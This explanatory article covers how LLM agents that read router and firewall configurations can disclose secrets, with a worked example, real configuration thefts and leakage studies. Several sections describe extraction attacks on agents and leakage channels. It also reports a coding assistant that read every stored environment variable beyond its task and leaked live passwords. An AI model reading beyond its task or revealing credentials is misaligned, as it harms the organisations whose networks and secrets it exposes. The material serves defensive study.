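# Sensitive-information disclosure by AI agents that can read network configurations and topology

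## What network agents read, and which parts are sensitive

A computer network runs on equipment such as routers, which pass traffic between networks, and firewalls, which decide what traffic may pass. Network engineers have begun to hand some of the work of maintaining this equipment to AI agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. To find out why an office has lost its connection, an agent reads the device settings, logs, trouble tickets and network map, as an engineer would. This material contains passwords, addresses and the rules that keep intruders out. If the agent reveals any of these to a person or system not entitled to have them, it has disclosed sensitive information. This can happen because an attacker tricks the agent or because the agent includes too much in an ordinary answer.

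An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop with access to tools, which are functions it can call, such as "show the configuration of router R1". The model only produces text, so a surrounding program recognises tool requests in that text, runs the tools, and adds their output to the text the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model gives an answer. Everything a tool returns therefore stays in the model's input for later steps, whether or not the task needed it.

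*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes each level of autonomy as a triple, A = (T_read, T_write, G). T_read is the set of tools that only read, T_write is the set of tools that can change something, and G is the set of checks and approvals that the agent cannot bypass. A read-only assistant is at the lowest level. This order is a poor guide to the risk of disclosure, because a read-only agent with access to every device in a company can reveal far more than an agent that can only restart one switch. It does suit the risk of outages, because an agent that cannot change anything cannot misconfigure a router.

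### How an agent reads a network

A device configuration is the text or structured data that controls how a router, switch or firewall behaves. A US National Security Agency press release (NSA (2022)) describes these configurations as plaintext files that direct a device's traffic and store secrets. A topology is the map of devices and links in a network. An agent can access both in several ways.

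The command line is the oldest interface to network devices. An engineer or an agent logs in, types a command such as "show interfaces" and gets text back. Each vendor has its own syntax. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a rule that traffic should prefer some links and avoid others. On Juniper equipment the engineer names the links by colour, while on Cisco equipment the same rule is written as a pair of hexadecimal numbers.

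Structured interfaces avoid the dialects. NETCONF is a protocol that lets a program fetch or change a configuration as data with a fixed layout. YANG is the language that defines the layout as a tree of named branches, in which each leaf holds one setting. A program can fetch only the branch it needs, and an operator can set read permissions on branches. The trees are large. Lin and colleagues counted more than 150 settings for a simple switch with only the common features, so a modest network of eight such switches has more than 1,000.

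Besides the devices, sources of network information include inventory databases (which record what equipment exists and where it is), logs, monitoring systems, archives of old configurations and ticket systems. Bilal and colleagues treat all of these as systems an operations agent works with. According to Lin and colleagues, a request may depend on the current topology, interface names, the addressing scheme, the routing protocols in use and the access control lists (the rules for which traffic may pass). An intruder planning an attack would want much the same information. Because the agent needs this sensitive data to do its work, withholding it cannot solve the problem on its own.

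The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets agents find and call tools offered by a separate program, the MCP server. *Applicability of MCP for the Network Management* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at Huawei, Telefónica, Deutsche Telekom and Orange, describes how MCP could be used to manage networks. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document circulated at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards, and this version expired in August 2026. In the draft, an operator types a request in ordinary language. The MCP client, a module on the agent's side, gets a list of available tools from the server, with their descriptions and parameters. The model picks a tool and fills in the parameters, the client sends the call, and the server runs the matching command on the device. The output returns through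 the client to the model, which summarises it.

The draft describes one arrangement in which the MCP server translates calls into NETCONF or a similar protocol, and another in which the device itself offers its entire command line as tools. Yang and colleagues have the client obtain authorisation before it calls any tool. Their security section discusses crashes, delays and mistaken operations, but not what a permitted tool's output may reveal, or to whom.

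### Agents already at work

ShowNet is a large demonstration network that engineers build each year for the Interop Tokyo trade exhibition and dismantle two weeks later. In 2025 it had about 700 devices from many vendors, in 21 racks and at nine outlying points. Nakamura and Eguchi gave ShowNet's engineers a chatbot that could get information from the network itself, and reported the results in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026). The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which newer models have long since overtaken, on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

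The chatbot could read a great deal:

- **Live devices.** One MCP server offered two tools, the first to list devices and the second to send a command to any of them. The server gave the model no list of commands to choose from, so the model composed them from its own knowledge. By the end it had operated 69 devices. Nakamura and Eguchi had switched off the server's ability to change configurations.
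- **Documents.** A searchable store held the year's design documents and operation guide, together with the configurations of 166 devices from the previous year's network.
- **Tickets.** A second MCP server let the model list tickets and open any of them in full. Engineers filed 384 in the two weeks.
- **Topology.** The standing instructions that the model received with every conversation contained a diagram of the backbone, with router names, link speeds and the connections to outside providers.

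In those instructions, Nakamura and Eguchi told the model to keep the guidance internal and said it did not need to be disclosed to the user, but nothing enforced this. They describe no step for removing passwords from the old configurations before adding them to the store. This may have been reasonable for a temporary network run by invited engineers, but a bank that copied the design would face different risks.

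Over two weeks, 105 engineers held 815 conversations with the chatbot. They rated 389 of its responses, a tenth of the total, and 68.1% of those ratings were positive. Rating was voluntary, so the rated responses may not represent the rest. The model sent 1,427 commands to devices, and 14.9% failed because of syntax errors. Answers that drew on both the documents and the live devices did best, with 79.1% of ratings positive, against 61.4% for documents alone. The access that exposes the most data was therefore also the most helpful. This comparison is only suggestive, because the chatbot uses different tools for different questions, but it shows why engineers will want agents with broad read access.

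The experts who ran the network were more likely than the junior engineers to have the chatbot check live devices and find faults; these two uses made up 37.9% of their topics. The junior engineers used it more as a tutor, and 35% of their topics concerned the analysis of configurations. Some pasted pieces of a live configuration into the chat themselves, and restrictions on tools would not stop data from reaching a model this way. Nakamura and Eguchi measured helpfulness and did not count disclosures, so the study shows how much an agent in real use can read, but not how much of that data was improperly disclosed.

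The most recent figures on how common such agents are come from Cisco, which sells both network equipment and agents to run it. Cisco surveyed 1,000 IT and network managers with the research firm Omdia and announced the results in September 2026. Desmond (2026), in *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role*, reports that three-quarters of respondents use AI in network operations in some form, and that 51% have agents in production that take corrective action. Eighty per cent would accept AI in a highly or fully autonomous role, though most of these (56% of all respondents) want a human to approve the actions. The respondents work at organisations with 500 or more employees, some of which already let agents reroute traffic or cut off a suspicious computer without prior approval, according to Europa Press' *El 84% de las empresas esperan gestionar sus redes con agentes*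 (2026).

Cisco's own preview, *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), gives the 51% once as a share of organisations that already use AI and once as a share of all organisations. If the first is correct, the share of all respondents would be nearer 38%. The preview also counts 1,396 respondents, while the press reports and Cisco's product page give 1,000. *The Agentic Network* (Kinney, 2026) reports that Cisco counts human validation among the conditions for trusting autonomous operation. Even at 38%, though, agents that read live networks are no longer an experiment, and an agent that cuts off a suspicious computer must first have read data showing where the computer was.

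### A worked example

Marlow Logistics, an invented company, has a head office and one branch. Router R1 serves the head office, and router R2 serves the branch. A virtual private network (VPN), which is an encrypted tunnel across the internet, connects the two sites. At the head office, a firewall, FW1, sits between R1 and the payroll server. On Monday morning, the branch manager opens a ticket saying that nobody at the branch has been able to open payroll since the branch moved to a new floor on Saturday, although email still works.

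Here are the relevant parts of the three configurations, in simplified Cisco-style notation. Comments start with an exclamation mark and assign numbers to ten sensitive items, each a fact or value that some recipients should not have.

```
! R1, head office router
version 17.3                              ! item 1
username netadmin secret 8 (hash)         ! item 2
snmp-server community heron-42            ! item 3
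vpn key 6 (encrypted text)                ! item 4
interface Tunnel1
  description Only link to branch R2      ! item 5
interface Port3
  description Leased line, Orrin Foods    ! item 6

! R2, branch router
interface Port1
  description Branch staff
  address 10.6.0.1/24                     ! item 7

! FW1, firewall in front of payroll
name PAYROLL 10.1.8.25                    ! item 8
permit 10.5.0.0/24 to PAYROLL port 443    ! item 9
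permit 198.51.100.7 to any                ! item 10
deny any to any
```

The fault is in item 9. The firewall still allows 10.5.0.0/24, the 256 addresses that begin with 10.5.0, which the branch used until Saturday. Staff on the new floor have addresses that begin with 10.6.0, as item 7 shows, and the firewall blocks those.

To work this out, an agent could read the ticket, look up in the inventory which devices lie between the branch and payroll, check R2 for the addresses the staff now have, check R1 for a route back to them, and read the rules on FW1. It needs items 7, 8 and 9 for the diagnosis, but if its only tool for reading a device returns the whole configuration, it collects all ten. The call to R1 alone returns six sensitive items that the diagnosis doesn't need, when one line about routes would have been enough.

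| Item | What it is | Kind | Needed for this ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software version of R1 | Structure | No |
| 2 | Administrator's password, hashed | Credential | No |
| 3 | Monitoring password, in plain text | Credential | No |
| 4 | Key of the VPN tunnel, encrypted | Credential | No |
| 5 | The tunnel is the only link to the branch | Structure | No |
| 6 | Name of a customer with a leased line | Identifier | No |
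| 7 | Address range of the branch staff | Identifier | Yes |
| 8 | Address of the payroll server | Identifier | Yes |
| 9 | Rule admitting the old branch range to payroll | Policy | Yes |
| 10 | Rule admitting an outside contractor everywhere | Policy | No |

Marlow could reasonably have marked more items as sensitive, such as the account name "netadmin". A fixed list of ten makes it possible to count later how many were disclosed.

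### Four kinds of sensitive item

The table sorts the items by the harm that follows if an outsider learns them.

Credentials are passwords and keys. They can give direct access to anyone who obtains them, but they are also the easiest sensitive items to fix after a leak. Once Marlow knows that item 3 has leaked, for example, an engineer can change it the same morning.

Identifiers are addresses, hostnames and the names of customers or staff. They don't grant access by themselves, but an intruder already inside the network could use item 8 to find payroll without searching for it, which would make the intruder easier to detect. Disclosing a customer's name can do harm without any intrusion, for example if the contract requires confidentiality.

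Structure covers links, single points of failure and software versions. An attacker can learn from item 5 that one tunnel carries all of the branch's access to head office, so disrupting it would cut the branch off. Item 1 helps the attacker narrow down which published flaws may still work against R1. Structure is slower to change than a password. Marlow can update the software in a night, but a second link to the branch costs money and probably means waiting weeks for a provider.

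Policy means the rules on who may reach what. Item 10 is the most sensitive line in the example, although it contains no secret in the usual sense. It shows that one address outside the company is allowed to reach every machine behind the firewall, so an attacker who reads it would know to break into the contractor's computer first.

The categories overlap. Item 9, a firewall rule, is policy but also contains an identifier, because firewall rules include addresses. An agent that paraphrases the rule without the numbers still discloses part of the policy.

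The IETF's guidelines for writing YANG modules provide an outside standard for checking this scheme. Under them, each module should have a security section that names the readable data that may be sensitive in some networks and explains why. The standard module for system management (RFC 7317) lists user accounts, because they hold user names and password information, and platform data, because it helps identify the operating system. The module for access control lists (RFC 8519) includes the rules in force, because a reader who knows them can craft a better attack. Items 1, 2, 9 and 10 in the Marlow example all have counterparts in these modules, and only one of the four is a credential. The designers of these interfaces have long considered much more than passwords worth protecting from readers.

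The lists are an incomplete standard of sensitivity. They do not rank the data, and they classify it by field, although a free-text description field may hold nothing of interest on one interface and a customer's name (as in item 6) on the next. They also miss facts that an agent infers from several harmless fields.

### Why the form of a stored password matters

Items 2, 3 and 4 are all credentials, but leaking each would have different consequences because the devices store them in different forms. Cisco marks the form with a number before the stored value, and its guidance sorts the forms by whether anyone can turn that value back into the password.

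Type 0 is plain text. Whoever sees the configuration has the password. Item 3, the monitoring password, is in this position.

Some types are reversible, meaning the device can recover the original secret from the scrambled value it stores. Type 7 uses an old cipher that gives almost no protection, so a leaked Type 7 value is best treated as a leaked password. Type 6 uses AES, a modern encryption standard, with a master key, so a leaked value is of little use to someone who does not have that key. Devices store some secrets reversibly because they sometimes need the original. For example, R1 has to prove to R2 that it knows the tunnel key, and it cannot do that with an irreversible value. According to IT World Canada's *Use toughest available password protection for Cisco devices, NSA tells admins*, Type 6 exists so that the device can decrypt the secret, and the NSA accepts it for VPN equipment.

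A device doesn't need to recover an administrator's password, so it can store a hash instead. A hash function turns a password into a string of fixed length and has no practical inverse. When someone logs in, the device hashes what the person typed and compares the result with the stored string. An attacker who has the string can only guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. A salt, which is a random value mixed into each hash, prevents the attacker from preparing one table of answers for every device. Repeating the hash function slows down guessing, because if each hash takes n rounds, g guesses take about g × n rounds. Type 8, which Marlow uses for item 2, has an 80-bit salt and n = 20,000, according to Cisco, so a million guesses take about 20 billion rounds.

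A hash is still not safe to hand out. Ordinary hardware can compute the twenty billion rounds needed for a million guesses, enough to find a password such as the company's name followed by the year. Older hashes are even weaker, and Cisco's guidance describes its Type 4 as a weak implementation. NSA's *Cisco Password Types* (2022) cites an earlier government alert about attackers who took hashed passwords from configurations and went on to compromise the devices. It recommends Type 8 for passwords, Type 6 for VPN keys, and a second login factor wherever possible. *Best Practices for Cisco Device Configuration* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reported that weak types were still in use and that attackers were collecting configurations through a legacy feature of the devices.

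Two configuration lines that look alike can differ greatly in what they reveal. An agent instructed to "never reveal passwords" would still have to decide whether a hash counts as one.

### What thieves have done with configurations

The following thefts, none of which involved an AI agent, show how valuable the same files are to someone who should not have them.

In September 2025 the firewall maker SonicWall disclosed that intruders had broken into the cloud service where its customers back up their firewall configurations. The company first said that under 5% of firewalls were affected. After an investigation with the security firm Mandiant, it confirmed that the intruders had accessed the files of every customer who had used the service. Mandiant attributed the theft to a state-sponsored group, according to Help Net Security's *SonicWall cloud backup hack was the work of a state actor*.

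The SonicWall case shows the risk from the other three kinds of information largely apart from the risk from credentials. SonicWall's software had encrypted the passwords and keys in each file individually. The rest of the file was only encoded, so anyone could read it after a simple conversion. The thieves therefore probably could not use the credentials at once, but they could read the rules, addresses and enabled services. SonicWall still warned that possession of the files could increase the risk of targeted attacks. It also told customers to reset their credentials, starting with devices that had services open to the internet.

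Whether such an attack followed is in dispute. Marquis, a Texas company that makes software for banks, sued SonicWall after suffering a ransomware attack. SC Media's *Marquis takes legal action against SonicWall over ransomware intrusion* reports that the complaint alleges the attackers got in using details from the stolen configuration, including emergency passcodes. TechRadar's *Marquis confirms data breach, point finger of blame at SonicWall firewall* reports that SonicWall denies a direct connection.

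The evidence of reuse is stronger for Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state. SecurityWeek, citing the Defense Department, reports that the group stole 1,462 configurations in 2023 and 2024 from about 70 US government and infrastructure bodies in 12 sectors, including communications and energy. In 2024 it also broke into the network of one state's Army National Guard and took administrator credentials and network diagrams that could help it enter other units' networks, according to a Department of Homeland Security memo reported by Defense One (2025). At least one stolen configuration was later used to exploit a weakness in another government agency's network, according to SecurityInfoWatch's article on the memo, *DHS Warns Salt Typhoon Hack Could Expose National Guard, State Networks*.

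*Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI on overlapping activity, describes attackers who focus on the large backbone routers of telecom operators and the routers at the edge of customers' networks. Once inside a router, they look for the login of any automated system that backs up configurations, such as RANCID, and use it to find and enter other devices. That login is worth stealing because a backup system needs an account on every device it backs up. An LLM agent that diagnoses faults across a whole network needs similarly broad access. Unlike RANCID, it also takes requests in plain language and reads text that strangers may have written.

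## What counts as disclosure, and through which channels it happens

Disclosure occurs when a sensitive item reaches a recipient not entitled to it, either exactly or in a form from which the recipient can infer it. Marlow's agent reads all ten sensitive items when it investigates the payroll fault, but this does not by itself settle whether it has disclosed any of them. To judge a case, one has to name the item, the recipient and the rule that bars that recipient from having it.

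An agent discloses an item of information to a recipient if the recipient can recover the item from what it receives and the rules do not entitle the recipient to it. The same firewall rule can be routine in a message between two engineers and a disclosure in an email to a customer.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026), a study of systems in which several LLM agents work together, defines a violation in almost the same way, but adds that the recipient must be able to recover the value. If an agent receives an encrypted account number that it is not entitled to and cannot decrypt, nothing has leaked. By that test, a stranger who sees item 4, the encrypted tunnel key, has not yet obtained the key. The hashed password in item 2 is harder to classify because recovery depends on how easy the password is to guess. Marlow can avoid the problem by treating the stored text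 itself as the sensitive item.

The emphasis on recipients is older than LLM agents. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, describes the theory of contextual integrity. According to this theory, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the context, who sends and receives it, and the norms for passing it on, not only on whether the information is secret.

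### What the definition leaves out

An agent can access sensitive information without disclosing it. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines two sets for each trial. U, which the paper calls internal exposure, is the set of sensitive items that the system selects for its work. V, which it calls external leakage, is the set of sensitive items that an outsider can recover from what the system lets them see. Marlow's agent can have ten items in U and none in V.

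Memorisation is also a separate problem. A language model sometimes repeats passages from its training text, and it can do so without calling any tools, so restricting the agent's access to routers would not help. The two problems can overlap if a model provider trains on Marlow's configurations against Marlow's wishes. The disclosure then happens when the provider keeps the text for training, regardless of what the model later repeats.

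The definition also excludes thefts that never involve the agent, such as the theft of SonicWall's backup files from storage. If the intruders had read the same files in an agent's logs, the case would count because the agent would have been part of the route.

### Hard cases at Marlow

Suppose Marlow has written down who may know what. Its network engineers may see everything in the configurations. Branch staff may learn whether a fault exists and when someone will fix it, but may not see addresses, device names or firewall rules. Outside contractors may learn nothing about devices they do not maintain.

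**The agent reads everything and reports only the fault.** It tells an engineer that the rule on FW1 still admits the branch's old addresses. The engineer is entitled to know that, so the answer is not a disclosure, even though the agent also read seven items it didn't need. Marlow has good reason to cut that access, but if it counted each unneeded read as a disclosure, nearly every diagnosis would be a breach. Posting the same sentence in the ticket is a disclosure, because the branch manager can read the ticket and now knows the firewall's name and part of item 9. Although the agent needed item 9 for the diagnosis, the manager who asked for the diagnosis was not entitled to it.

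If the agent gives an engineer a password the engineer did not need, Marlow's rules do not count it as a disclosure, because engineers may see everything. Some organisations use stricter rules, such as the purpose-based access control described by Lahjouji and Colaco, in which permission depends on the reason for the access as well as the person's role. Under such a rule, showing the monitoring password to an engineer who is fixing a firewall would be a disclosure. An organisation has to choose between these rules before it starts counting, or it could pick whichever rule gives the total it wants. Even under the looser rule, the password is now in the chat history, which may have other readers.

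An agent can disclose information by the way it refuses to give it. Suppose a contractor asks what stands between R1 and the payroll server, and the agent replies that it may not discuss FW1. The contractor has learned that a device called FW1 exists. If the agent had replied that it discusses only the devices a contractor maintains, its reply would have been the same whether or not there was a firewall. One way to test for this kind of disclosure is to change the hidden fact, ask again, and see whether the reply changes.

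A model can disclose part of a secret by explaining why it withheld it. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), an experiment on secrets in a model's standing instructions, researchers asked the model MiMo to repeat a list of short strings, one of which matched part of its secret. In some runs, MiMo repeated all the others and explained that it had left one out because it overlapped with confidential information, which revealed the matching string.

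How far "inferable" should reach is debatable. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) shows that a secret in a model's input slightly shifts the word probabilities in an answer about something else, and that an observer with a copy of the model and its prompt template can use the shift to test guesses at the secret. Few of the people who talk to Marlow's agent could do that. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for simpler inferences in 2,954 cases where one channel might have given a value away without stating it, 3,195 pairs of channels and 172,949 pairs of agents. They found none, because their manual audit rejected every apparent success. But they tracked values such as account numbers and diagnoses, and facts about a network's structure are probably easier to infer. For example, anyone with a complete list of R2's interfaces could work out that the branch has only one link to head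 office, which is item 5.

**The agent sends everything to an outside model provider under contract.** If Marlow uses a model that another company runs, that company receives all ten items. If the contract permits the provider to process the text and the rules allow Marlow to send it, the provider is an entitled recipient and this is not disclosure. But if Marlow's contract with Orrin Foods, the customer in item 6, forbids sharing the customer's name with third parties, the agent discloses item 6 the first time it sends R1's configuration to the model. Marlow must also rely on the provider to keep the text from everyone else.

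### Who can see each channel

A channel is a route by which information leaves the agent. With a chatbot, a company could rely on checking the final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that agents have no such single checkpoint, because sensitive data passes through queries, tool calls and stored notes before there is an answer to check. Ogundoyin and Ikram list seven channels. Their list omits the model provider because they ran their main model on their own machines, so the table below adds it.

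| Channel | Example at Marlow | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Diagnosis posted in the ticket | The person who asked, and everyone who can open the ticket |
| Tool arguments | Web search for known faults in version 17.3 | Whoever runs the tool, here a search company |
| Tool results | The full configuration of R1 | The operator of the MCP server, and users if the chat window displays tool output |
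| Messages to other agents | Handover to an agent that writes notices to customers | The other agent, and whoever runs it |
| Shared memory | A note that payroll is at 10.1.8.25 | Later sessions, possibly with other users |
| Logs and visible reasoning | A record of each step | Administrators, support staff, suppliers of monitoring software |
| Files the agent makes | A fault report or a repair script | Anyone who receives the file |
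| Model provider | The whole input, at every step | The provider, and any company that relays the request |

Tool arguments are easy to overlook because they look like questions. The web search in the table reveals to the search company which software version Marlow runs (item 1), even if the agent's final answer never mentions it. Tool results mostly go to the agent, but the program that carries them may keep a copy. Memory is the channel whose readers are hardest to predict, since the agent may write a note while helping an engineer and retrieve it a month later while helping a contractor.

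The model provider usually receives the most information, because the model's input includes every earlier tool result. With the ShowNet chatbot, everything the devices returned also went to Microsoft's cloud.

### Measurements of separate channels

Two 2026 studies measure leakage separately for each channel. Neither tested network agents or used device configurations, so their results are evidence about LLM agents in general.

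Huang and colleagues studied deliberate extraction using four small systems they built. Two kept a memory of 200 earlier records, one answered from a store of five documents, and one passed private data through a tool. An attacker who could only type requests sent each system 30 queries meant to extract the private items. The researchers repeated this five times on each of five models, all from early 2026 or before (Qwen 3.5-plus, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and two versions of MiniMax). The ranges below run from the model that leaked least to the one that leaked most.

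| Where the items came out | Attempts that recovered at least one item | Attempts that recovered every item the system had selected |
|---|---|---|
| Output based on memory | 100% | 100% |
| Answers based on documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Tool arguments | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool results repeated to the attacker | 37–100% | 36–100% |

The ranges for tools are wide because the models fell into two groups. DeepSeek and GPT-4o disclosed at least one item in nearly every attempt, while the other three did so in 27% to 40% of attempts. Those three disclosed information somewhat more often through repeated tool results than through tool arguments. But the gap is only nine to eleven percentage points, and Qwen's figure for tool arguments has a standard deviation of 35 points, so it is uncertain which channel discloses more.

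When the researchers reworded the tool prompts to remove the explicit requests for private data, leakage fell to at most 3% through tool arguments and 7% through repeated results, so nearly all of the leakage in this set-up needed an attacker. They also annotated 200 outputs by hand and found that 100 leaked something useful. A search for exact matches would have missed 12 of those. Similarly, a script that searches an agent's answers for "10.1.8.25" would miss "the payroll machine is number 25 on the 10.1.8 network".

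Ogundoyin and Ikram studied agents doing ordinary cooperative work, mostly without an attacker. They took 485 scenarios in business, finance, healthcare and law from the AgentLeak benchmark. Each scenario has protected values and a policy on which of them the agents may release. They ran every scenario twice on each of eight frameworks (the software that connects agents and passes messages between them), changing only one protected value between the two runs. All eight frameworks used the same model, Qwen3-32B, with the same prompts and tools. The 7,760 runs produced 214,853 recorded events. They searched for leaks with exact matching, then with patterns for things like card numbers, and then with a second language model that judged paraphrases. On 299 difficult cases that people had labelled, the judge found 94% of the leaks, and 91% of the leaks it flagged were real.

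Tool inputs and outputs had the highest leakage rates, followed by files, messages between agents, and then shared memory. Final answers leaked substantially less. AgentLeak's own results, which Ogundoyin and Ikram cite, are consistent with this. Messages and memory leaked 2.1 times as often as the final output, and an audit of the output alone missed 41.7% of violations. An engineer who checks only what Marlow's agent tells people would probably miss much of what it reveals.

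The tool channels' top ranking needs careful interpretation, because a tool call in this study usually has no identified reader, and 95.8% of the tool-argument events crossed no boundary between agents. The researchers counted protected values that appeared where the policy did not allow them. Whether someone unentitled could read such a value depends on who runs the tool. If the agent sends a payroll address to Marlow's own router, the only new reader may be whoever looks after the logs, whereas a web search sends the same address to another company.

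In a separate count in the same paper, Ogundoyin and Ikram looked only at what the agents themselves wrote. Across 970 runs, they found 311 first-time disclosures in answers, messages, logs and files, compared with 86 in tool arguments and notes to memory. The two counts use different measures and group the channels differently, so they do not contradict each other. Still, the test software that supplied the tool results may account for part of the high rate for tools. The finding that a good deal leaks outside the final answer is better supported.

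The overall leakage rate was 21.4%, but it varied by framework, from 0.29% with Google ADK to 43.4% with AutoGen. LlamaIndex leaked little, but where the researchers could check a value against the original, it had reproduced it correctly only 36% of the time, so a low leakage rate is not always a good sign. When one agent asked another to confirm a specific value, 25.9% of those turns disclosed it, compared with at most 2.7% for any other kind of turn. At Marlow, such a request might be "Is payroll still at 10.1.8.25?"

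Ogundoyin and Ikram use "topology" to mean the pattern of links between agents, not the layout of a computer network. They compared a pair of agents with larger teams: a coordinator with six workers, groups of four, seven and ten in which everyone could talk to everyone, and a hierarchy of seven. The share of scenarios with at least one disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the recipients changed. In the larger teams, protected values reached at least one of the added agents, none of which was entitled to them, in 34% to 52% of scenarios. With other models, this figure ranged from about 9% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 66% for GPT-5-mini.

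Gemini's figure is low, but its disclosure rate varied by kind of data. In the hierarchy, it passed on structured identifiers, such as phone and account numbers, in at most 3.7% of cases, but internal notes in 36.4%. A network agent with the same pattern would withhold the monitoring password but tell the agent that writes customer notices that an outside contractor can reach every machine at head office.

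### The Azure SRE Agent flaw

In April 2026, a flaw in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent exposed several of these channels at once. The commercial service investigates faults in a company's cloud systems (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large computer systems running). It is an operations agent rather than specifically a network agent, but it does similar work with similar access.

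The service checked that a caller had a valid login but not that the caller had permission to see that particular customer's agent, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29903 · Microsoft · Azure Sre Agent* (2026). People from other organisations could therefore see credentials and follow the agent's activity live, including its commands, conversations, reasoning and tool calls, without the victims noticing. Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at the security company Enclave AI, found the flaw, according to Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026).

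Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-32173, appeared on 2 April. It rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10 and lists an official fix. Microsoft runs the whole service, so it was responsible for making the fix on its own systems. On 3 April, CISA recorded no known exploitation, but this is only mildly reassuring because the eavesdropping was silent. A second flaw in the same product followed in August, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) rates it at 9.9. It let users with some access give themselves more, so it concerns control of the agent more than disclosure.

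In the April case, the credentials were visible to an outsider as they passed through the agent's tool calls. The fault was not in the model behind the agent, since the exposure would have happened even if the model had refused every improper request and disclosed nothing sensitive in its answers.

### What happens at the model provider

Marlow's contract with its model provider determines whether the provider may receive the ten items. Until recently, there was little public evidence on whether the text stays with the provider. In November 2026, the security company Dragos published a large test. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) summarises it as two million prompts, three breached providers and ignored privacy settings.

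The method relies on canaries, bait that raises an alarm when someone uses it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the team sent prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Every prompt contained unique web links and credentials, including working keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. If anyone opened a link or tried a key, Dragos could tell which prompt it came from. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Dragos* that the bait also included hostnames and passwords, which are found in device configurations.

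Attackers had broken into three companies that host models. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attackers took every bait request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including the couple of hundred AWS keys in those requests, and tried some of the keys within hours. Dragos reasonably inferred that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers handled them alongside the bait.

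Other prompts reached unexpected readers without a break-in. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the companies' statements, describes a marketplace in which the cheapest seller takes each request and can read and keep the customer's prompt. It also reports that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory collected links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests that asked for no data collection or for "zero data retention", a setting under which the provider should not routinely store a prompt after answering it. Some of the requests that attackers stole from hosting companies also used this setting.

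Many of these requests travel through intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which offers customers a single connection and passes each request to one of many model providers. According to the digest, these requests often go through more than one relay, and every relay receives the full prompt and response. Marlow might have a careful contract with the first company and none with the company that runs the model. After the findings, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the access points for particular models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that some of these withdrawals were precautionary and that the research showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. One provider, Together, acknowledged a leak of prompts in June and July, according to 杨's *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* (2026).

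An attempt to use a stolen key is strong evidence of theft, but an opened link is weaker evidence because security software opens links too. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said its monitoring system had copied links from some relayed requests, including some marked for zero retention, and had automatically visited some of those links. It said it had switched this off on the routes it had confirmed, and had found no sign that anything else in the prompts or answers reached third parties. However, a private link may itself be sensitive, and some of these customers had asked for no retention.

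Dragos did not name the breached providers, and it sells security products. Its results show that theft at providers happens, but not how likely it is to affect a particular company, especially one that deals directly with a single large provider. Running the model on Marlow's own machines would close this channel, though not the others. The test also cannot detect a thief who reads data without using the bait. This limit matters particularly for network data, because an attacker who tried Marlow's monitoring password could set off an alarm if the password were bait, but one who only read the firewall rule in item 10 would not.

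## Disclosure without an attacker

An agent can disclose sensitive information while doing exactly what an honest user asked. In the payroll ticket, the branch manager wants payroll working again and the engineer wants to find the fault, and neither is looking for secrets. The agent can still read far more than the diagnosis needs, copy some of it to people who should not have it, or combine harmless facts into a sensitive one.

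### Reading more than the question needs

When the agent checks whether R1 has a route back to the branch's new addresses, its only tool for reading devices returns R1's whole configuration. The model finds the line about routes and moves on to FW1, but items 1 to 6 remain in its input.

So far, the model provider is the only new recipient of the data. But the monitoring password is now part of the input the model will use to write its reply to the ticket. If the engineer next asks, in the same conversation, for a summary of the leased line to send to Orrin Foods, the model could copy the password into it. A tool that returned only routes would have kept the password out of the input.

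*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that did something similar. During a routine code review, it could not find its settings file, so it read all the variables stored on the computer and leaked live passwords. The assistant admitted that it had repeatedly read entire settings files over ten sessions.

Debugging output is another way for unneeded secrets to enter the model's input. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that add an ability to an agent. In a random sample of 17,022 skills, a tenth of a large public marketplace, they found 520 that leaked credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 were carelessly written. The carelessly written skills had 1,371 faults, 73.5% of which were statements that print or log a secret. Programmers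 use such statements to check their work and often forget to remove them. In ordinary software the text appears on the programmer's own screen, but an agent's surrounding program captures it and passes it to the model, and a user can then ask the model for it.

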